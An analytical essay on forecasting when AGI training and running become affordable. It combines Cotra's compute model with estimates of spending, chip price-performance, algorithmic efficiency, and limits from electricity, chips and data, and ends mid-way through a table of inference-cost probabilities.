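Someone who thinks that AGI needs 10³³ FLOP still has to work out when a developer could pay for that much. Cotra did this for each year from 2025 to 2100, using three quantities: what the developer would spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how much more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. Their product is the effective compute of the largest run in year *t*:

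effective compute(t) = spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020(t).

The last factor converts physical FLOP into the 2020 terms that the anchors use. The probability that a developer can afford training by year *t* is then the share of Cotra's distribution of possible requirements at or below that year's effective compute. For example, if a forecaster sees a 30% chance that training requires 10³² FLOP or less, the probability reaches 30% in the year when effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP. This probability covers only compute, and a developer could have enough compute without knowing what to build.

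### Cotra's inputs

Cotra expected spending on training to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. She assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all. From then on:

- Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. With GDP growing 3% a year, spending gets there in the early 2040s.
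- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude.
- The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

For the algorithms, as Epoch AI explains, she relied on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The study found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, but she adopted a noticeably slower rate. Some caution made sense, because researchers could practise on image recognition every day but can't practise on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet.

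With these inputs, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The sum for 2030

A simplified version of the calculation uses an illustrative distribution for the training requirement, not Cotra's. The distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10³³ FLOP using 2020 methods and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the requirement is between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every three years.

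By 2030, spending has doubled two and a half times, to $5.7 billion. The price of compute has halved twice, so a dollar buys 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the training run uses 9.1 × 10²⁷ physical FLOP. Ten years of algorithmic progress since 2020 multiply this by 2^(10/3), or about 10. The result is 4.04 orders of magnitude, or 1.35 standard deviations, below the median. About 9% of a bell curve lies below that point.

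Suppose that, from the same 2025 start, physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Their product then grows 15-fold a year, or about 759,000-fold (15⁵) over five years.

| | 2025 | 2030, Cotra's growth rates | 2030, 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10³⁰ |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 772 |
| Effective FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 9.6 × 10³² |
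| Orders of magnitude below the median | 5.90 | 4.04 | 0.02 |
| Probability that training is affordable | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Cotra's inputs amount to growth of about 2.3 times a year, so the two forecasts differ by four orders of magnitude after five years. Faster growth in physical compute alone would raise the 9% to 26%, and faster algorithmic progress would raise it to 24%.

The example's 9% is close to Cotra's 8% partly by luck. Extending the example to 2050 with her spending limit gives nearly 80%, compared with her 47%. Her figure is lower because her distribution is centered higher and has a long upper tail, and because she also limited how far algorithms could improve.

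The 50% estimate has its own flaw, which biases it downward. It keeps the same 2025 starting point, so it assumes that algorithmic progress was slow until 2025 and fast afterward. If efficiency had instead grown threefold a year since 2020, it would have risen 243-fold by 2025, and the probability for 2030 would be 73%. This version is more consistent and comes closer to the 1.5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP estimated above for the models of 2026.

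Fifteenfold growth is near the middle of what people in the field now use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to 10 times a year. At that rate the example gives 38%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use 1.4, 3.57 and 2.8, which multiply to 14. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound. Raising the product to the fifth power greatly magnifies any error in it.

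### What the largest runs cost

Companies seldom publish what a training run cost, so analysts work it out from the FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

To find how much computation a dollar buys, multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, then divide by the hourly rent. Utilisation is the fraction of the advertised peak speed that a real run achieves. The study assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for its chips, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the middle of both ranges, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the figure Cotra had assumed for 2025. The ends of the ranges give 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

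Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, renting the hardware for that run would cost around $1.3 billion, or between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion at the extremes. The cost could be higher because utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's own cost estimates, which reach hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive run. Those estimates spread the hardware's purchase price over its life and add energy, but leave out the profit that a company renting out the hardware would charge. Developers can therefore report quite different costs for the same run, depending on whether they own or rent their chips.

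The cost of training in 2030 depends more on how fast the cost grows than on where it starts, and estimates of the growth rate also disagree. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 3.5 times a year. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, shows the record cost rising only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubling each year. Companies have become more secretive about their newest models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive ones.

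Starting from $1 billion in 2025, these rates lead to training runs costing about $525 billion, $180 billion and $32 billion in 2030. The highest exceeds Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP, and the lowest is still over five times what she projected. With chips improving at the current rate and everything else in the fast version of the example unchanged, the probability is 51%, 45% or 35% respectively. The sixteenfold disagreement about spending changes the probability by only 16 percentage points because the requirement might be anywhere across a dozen orders of magnitude. Whether any company would want to spend $180 billion on one run is a question about incentives.

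### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Astral Codex Ten took a lower figure, 3.6, from Epoch's data, and Genewein and colleagues use about four for the largest runs of the past decade. The rate depends on which models and years an analyst includes.

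Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using better chips and running them for longer. Run length will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can finish before one that started earlier with older ones. On the current trend, frontier runs reach nine months around 2027. If run length then stops growing and nothing replaces it, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the 50% in the example becomes 44%. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, if they can get them.

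As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out, the leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but once they hold most of the supply, their compute can only grow as fast as the world's.

Epoch AI measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It finds that price-performance has grown about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, faster than the 2.5 years Cotra assumed. However, the data cover only twelve quarters, and the growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

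The figure uses each chip's peak speed and its purchase price without the server around it, and it counts chips sold rather than chips in operation. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit margin, whereas for Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own use, Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's older H100, so a developer that designs its own chips may be able to afford a given training run years before one that buys them.

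This uncertainty matters little over five years. Chips that improve by 49% a year will be 7.3 times better value by 2030, compared with 4 times at Cotra's rate. For a $180 billion run, the two rates give 45% and 41%.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three factors to measure, because nobody sells it and it has no unit. Analysts usually choose a level of performance and estimate how much less compute developers need to reach it each year. The estimate depends heavily on how they define performance.

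The most cited estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is based on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors from over 6 down to 1.8.

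The estimate of about 6 times a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' results on different tests to place them on a single capability scale. As a check, the paper fits a line through models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Test results are closer to what forecasters want to know, since people use language models to solve problems and not just to predict text. But a developer can train a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

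Both studies cover language models. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* compares a distribution of compute requirements with growing compute, much as Cotra did. It starts from computer vision, where efficiency has improved by 2.5 times (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year, and the user must choose a multiplier for how well that rate carries over to transformative systems. Every forecast of this kind needs such a multiplier, and in most it is implicitly set to one.

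*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put algorithmic progress at a factor of three or four a year: Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). These sources agree less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of *running* models. That price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a fixed benchmark score, and they reached about 3 by looking only at open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so this figure can't simply go into a formula for training costs.

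Anson Ho reviews the estimates, including his own, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and finds that their error bars range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a system that reasons and follows instructions. Ho's best guess for all training together is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

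### When the factors don't multiply

The formula treats algorithmic progress as separate from physical compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, the efficiency advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over the LSTM, an older design, grew with compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP, the scale of the largest models a few years ago, puts the advantage at more than 20,000 times.

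So the same invention is far more useful to a developer with a lot of compute. The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli estimates that a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, mainly the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

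If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs grew. A forecaster who assumes that threefold algorithmic progress will continue after physical compute stops growing would then be far too optimistic, since most of that progress would stop too. The problem is smaller in the fast version of the example, because compute keeps growing throughout. Even so, the next thousandfold increase in compute may not bring the same extra gain, because that depends on whether current designs can improve further in this way.

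The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The scale argument can't easily explain that improvement, but better training data probably can, and he suspects that data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

### Catching up and going first

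The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. For *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted more.

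The lines range from about 2 times a year for one score to about 30,000 for another, and some rest on only two or three models. Commenters objected that later models are more likely to have trained for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. One suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the results, but without them the figures are still 16 and 44. The same commenter's forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a 13-fold fall, not far from Scher's own overall expectation of 20-fold, which has an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

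Catching up is easier than going first. A follower knows that a capability is achievable and often has some idea how to achieve it. It can also use the leader's model to produce training data, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Ho mentions, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

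Efficiency at the frontier is how much further a developer can get with a given amount of compute when there is no better model to learn from. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on how a much larger model built with old methods would have performed. Analysts have to extrapolate from small models, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows how risky that is. Efficiency at the frontier is still the relevant rate for the build condition, because the first AGI will have no earlier AGI to copy.

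Putting each rate into the fast version of the example shows how much depends on choosing the right one.

| Gain per year | What it measures | Probability that training is affordable by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (Cotra) | An assumption, based cautiously on image recognition | 26% |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | Compute to predict text equally well | 50% |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | Compute to reach the same place on a combined scale of benchmarks | 69% |
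| 10 (Ho's best guess) | All training compute, post-training included | 81% |
| 16 (Scher, median) | Compute to match a score that another model has already reached | 89% |
| 60 (Scher, weighted average) | The same, with more weight on some scores | 98% |

The last two rows are included as a warning against using them to forecast the first AGI, which would treat copying as invention and produce near-certainty. Even without them, the estimates run from 26% to 81%, a much wider range than disagreements over chip prices or training budgets produce. Better measurements of frontier efficiency would narrow that range more than better measurements of anything else in the formula.

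Catch-up rates help answer the later question of how soon other developers could afford the system after the first one has built it. With the hardware and algorithmic rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a fixed budget buys 3.9 times more effective compute each year, so a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget could afford the system about five years after the leader. With Scher's 16-fold rate, the delay is a little over two years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, is concerned with this process continuing until dangerous models fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

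### The research behind the final run

All these costs are for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the company experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed their spending.

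MiniMax's share might be higher because it is catching up, and a company that copies what works can skip some experiments. Anthropic has accused it of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. These are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

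The simplest adjustment for affordability is to assume that a developer can put only a tenth of its research compute budget into the final run. If the spending figures in the formula cover the whole budget, effective compute falls by one order of magnitude and the 50% in the example becomes 37%. If they cover only the final run, as Cotra's do, the developer needs a budget about ten times the figure in the formula.

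The formula already includes some of what that extra money buys, because it assumes algorithmic progress every year at no cost, and experiments produce a good part of that progress. A developer that cut its experiments to afford a bigger run would have more physical compute but worse algorithms. Still, the tenfold ratio probably can't hold as runs grow. A $180 billion run in 2030 would imply about $1.8 trillion of research compute at a single company, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Either final runs will take a much larger share of the budget by then, or they will cost much less than $180 billion.

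## Whether enough chips and electricity can be supplied

A developer with $180 billion for one training run may still be unable to carry it out, because the current price of a chip-hour applies only to chips already made and plugged in. In the short run, the output of chip factories and power stations is roughly fixed. A rich buyer can outbid the others, but this mostly raises the price and moves chips between companies. Total supply grows when new factories, data centres and power plants open, which takes years.

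Outbidding rivals for chips and power can help meet the build condition, because only one developer has to succeed. But this doesn't help if the training run needs more chips or power than anyone could assemble.

### From FLOP to chips, months and megawatts

To see what a training run would demand from suppliers, an analyst chooses a chip and a length for the run, then calculates

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds).

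A six-month training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the size of Grok 4's, would need 3.8 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. These have the computing power of 2.6 million Nvidia H100s, or 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates one Trainium2 at about 0.67 H100-equivalents, or 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation, it does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in six months.

Each chip draws up to 500 watts, so the chips alone need up to 1.9 gigawatts (GW). The other server parts, the network and the cooling also need power. Epoch AI reports that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW for some 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,600 watts each. At that ratio, the run needs 4 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 1 GW is enough for around a million American homes.

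At the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar used earlier, renting all this would cost $25 billion, which the largest companies could probably raise. The hardware would be harder to get, since Amazon shipped somewhat more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025 together, and no single site has close to 4 GW. New Carlisle alone would take 22 months to do the computation. In nine months, the longest run that makes economic sense, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or perhaps twice that with the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that many developers are adopting.

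### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, applies this kind of calculation to the whole industry. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and if that rate continued, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The paper estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by then.

| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
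|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | A minimum time for each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would be the first constraint and chips the second. That is only about a sixth of the physical compute in the fast version of the earlier example, where training runs grow fivefold a year. Capping the example's physical compute at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lowers its estimate from 50% to 39%.

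Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's supply, or 6 GW. On the Trainium2 assumptions above, it would need 80 GW. Some of the difference arises because Meta's chip utilisation was higher than 25%, but most comes from the improvements Epoch AI expected.

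It then estimated that American data centres, which had about 40 GW of capacity, might have 90 GW by 2030, and that ordinary computing would take 60 GW of that. If the best-supplied company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 GW, just above the 6 GW needed.

The 80% looks far too high compared with what companies do. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and a tenth of the company's share would be 1 GW. But a developer that badly wanted one enormous run could postpone its experiments, so this limits what companies will choose to do without making the run impossible.

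The estimate for data had the widest range. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. Under scaling laws, a model and its training data should grow in proportion, so 30 times the data supports roughly 900 times the compute. Images and video might triple the supply of data. Developers can also use existing models to write new training text. Epoch AI guessed that this would roughly double the compute needed, though nobody had yet shown that it worked for the main phase of training at the largest scale.

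Communication delay limits how fast a model can be trained, because the model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Each batch takes a minimum time, however many chips are used, because signals have to pass through the model's layers in order and travel between chips. Developers can put more data in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra data teaches the model very little. Training a larger model on more data therefore takes more batches, and each batch takes longer.

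Long distances between data centres need not prevent a very large training run. Epoch AI considered data centres spread around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where each update would take 110 milliseconds to go round the network twice. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links would need far more bandwidth than one of today's switches provides, but adding fibre is cheap compared with the chips.

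Three months later, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data would start to limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size of the run that Epoch AI had called feasible, and would rule out runs beyond 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Much larger batches could overcome these limits. The largest known run is still only a fortieth of the first threshold, so the ranking of constraints that put power first and communication last is largely untested.

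### Electricity in 2026

The forecast for single sites now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. New Carlisle has therefore reached the bottom of the 2030 range for a campus four years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since the middle of 2024. If that continued, it would reach 5 GW, the top of the range, in the autumn of 2028.

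Estimates of the power needed have also risen. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected in an April 2025 paper that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. Epoch AI thought the chips and money could be obtained but doubted that the power could, since no industrial facility uses nearly that much. In a later study, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW.

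Companies can build data centres faster than the grid can expand to supply them. They have been turning empty land into a working data centre in under two years, but Epoch AI found in 2024 that a new American power plant waited five years on average for a grid connection and that a transmission line took about ten. Transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating electricity on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. The largest proposed projects that Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) counted in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid. The total power in new proposals stayed at about the record level of 2025, but companies may announce more sites than they build.

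The hard part of supplying the electricity is getting gas plants, pipelines and transformers in time. Paying for the power stations would not be a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that a developer that had to fund every gas plant itself would add about 20% to its hardware costs at 2024 prices, and about 40% by 2030.

### Chips, memory and who gets them

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, and advanced packaging to join the two. The 2024 study correctly identified packaging and memory as the main constraints on chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the advanced processors.

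Packaging was the tightest constraint on chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. That is growth of roughly 160% in the first year and 87% in the second, compared with the 30% to 100% a year that the 2024 study had assumed for chip production.

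Memory then became the problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three main suppliers are effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Processors may run short next, because newer chips are moving to a manufacturing process with less spare capacity. So far, AI companies have been able to get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers. They can hardly do this for memory, because AI chips already use nearly all of it.

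Total supply is still growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold surge in 2023. Some signs point to further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, meanwhile, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

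By a rough calculation, chip supply is about on schedule to meet Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, provided the memory makers can keep up for three more years. The forecast's central estimate was that a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. It assumed that one run could use 26% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 385 million. Customers had received about 15 million by late 2025, and the stock tripled that year, so about 10 million of those were new. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will pass 385 million during 2029.

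Export controls have changed who gets the chips more than how many there are. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024 alone, just before new American rules closed that market, and American designers absorbed the supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. A forecast of when China could build AGI has to account for all this, but the build condition covers developers in any country. For American developers, the controls on memory probably made the shortage slightly less severe.

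### When compute grows more slowly

The computing capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, and new capacity worldwide has grown 2.5-fold a year. Both are slower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips can make up the difference only for a while. Supply may soon limit training. If fivefold growth continues, a run in 2027 would require 10²⁸ FLOP, and Google's Goodnight, the largest site scheduled for October of that year, would need nearly eight months to complete it at 25% utilisation.

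*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from Epoch AI, gives another reason to expect slowing. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because it is safer to scale up tenfold and see the result before deciding whether to continue. Each step was quick when developers could rent what they needed, but the next steps will take longer because they require new data centres and eventually new chip factories. Compute grows tenfold a year if a tenfold step takes one year, 3.2-fold if it takes two years and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

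*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text will run out around the same time. After that, compute for the main phase of training would take until about 2050 to grow as much as it is growing this decade.

The earlier example can show how slower growth in compute affects a forecast. In this version, physical compute grows fivefold a year until it reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027, then grows more slowly. The median requirement is still 10³³ FLOP using 2020 methods.

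| Yearly growth after 2027 | Physical FLOP in 2030 | Probability that enough compute is available by 2030 | Year it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 1.25 × 10³⁰ | 50% | 2030 |
| Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 38% | 2031 |
| Compute 1.5×, algorithms 3× | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 30% | 2032 |
| Compute 1.5×, algorithms 1.5× | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 20% | 2037 |

In the second row, developers' computing power grows only as fast as the world's supply of new chips. In the third, spending stops growing, so computing power increases only as chips improve. Neither delays the 50% date by much, because most of the progress comes from better algorithms. The last row shows a much longer delay, and it may be the more realistic slowdown if progress in algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, as some of the evidence on efficiency suggests.

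A slowdown also changes how the probability of AGI is spread across years. The final year before 2030 adds about 15 percentage points in the fast case and about three in the slowest. Someone who accepts *Slowdown After 2028* should therefore assign an unusually high chance to each year of this decade and a much lower one to each year of the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the expected wait becomes longer, whereas people usually expect the wait for a technology to shorten as it seems to get closer.

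There are reasonable replies to the case for expecting a slowdown. The single-site record keeps doubling on schedule, so lead times for data centres haven't visibly lengthened yet. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might well continue to the end of the decade, and that developers may get round the shortage of text by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. But they think it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. The essay's argument about money applies only if AI disappoints its investors, so it is better read as describing one possible future than as predicting a slowdown.

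### Delay or prevention

Most of these limits can be overcome with time. A transmission line begun in 2026 would carry its first power in about 2036, too late for a training run in 2030 but soon enough for a forecast that ends in 2043 or 2070. Such delays prevent the forecast outcome only if they last past the deadline, which is more likely when the forecast requires more chips and power. This is partly why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose target is enough machines by 2043 to do most of the world's work, give only a 46% chance that chips and power will grow enough.

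Memory chips should provide an early test of whether investment can end a shortage. Customers of SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. If output jumps a few years after the money arrives, as it did for packaging, the shortage lasted only as long as it took to add capacity. If prices keep climbing and output barely grows, something further up the supply chain is scarce, and forecasters would have to find out how long its supply takes to expand.

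The main indicator for electricity is whether the big data centers open on time. Epoch AI lists one at Cedar Rapids for November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion for January 2028, each with more than three times the computing power of Colossus 2. A delay of a few months would mean little, but finished buildings without power would suggest that on-site generation can't replace the grid at this scale.

Communication delay and data are more likely to be limits that money can't remove. Paying more doesn't make signals travel faster through a fibre. If utilisation collapsed in training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, however developers arranged the chips and batches, extra hardware would do little for that way of training. A data limit would be suggested if models kept improving at mathematics and code, where a computer can check their answers, but stalled at work that only people can judge.

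## What it would cost to run

Even if a developer can afford to train an AGI, hardly anyone will want to employ it if an hour of its work costs more than a person would charge for the same job. To compare the model with a wage, an analyst works out how many chips it occupies and what they rent for:

cost per hour = running FLOP/s ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip × price per chip-hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated this cost in 2023 using Nvidia's H100 chip. The chip could reach about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s under ideal conditions, and they assumed 10¹⁵ in practice. The cheapest cloud company they found charged $4.76 an hour per chip, but they assumed $2.50 for a very large and efficient operation. If the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, as they estimated, a machine that matches one person would need 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

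Their limit is $25 an hour. The lower figure has to fall by four orders of magnitude to meet it, and the higher one by five. They require a fall of at least five overall because the $25 also has to cover training and a robot body, which leaves only about $8 for running the model. Training is the easier of these two extra costs to manage if the model works for long enough. A $700 billion training run adds $10 an hour when spread over 70 billion hours of work.

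Better chips alone can't close a gap of this size, because they would still use too much electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an H100, with its cooling and its share of the server, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs ten cents an hour. A machine made of a million H100s would therefore use $100,000 of electricity an hour. A hundred million of these machines, enough to replace a large country's workforce, would draw roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore more than 99% sure that if AGI works at human cost by 2043, it will be because it needs far less compute than they think a brain uses.

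### From two distributions to 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very unsure how much less it might need. They consider ten possible requirements, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more, and give each a 10% chance. For hardware, they put 2% on no improvement in computation per dollar, 50% on a tenfold gain, 40% on a hundredfold gain, 6% on a thousandfold gain and 2% on ten thousandfold or more. A smaller requirement can make do with a smaller gain, so the two distributions combine like this:

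| Running compute for one human equivalent | Hardware gain that brings it under $25 an hour | Chance of at least that gain | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | Out of reach | – | 0% |

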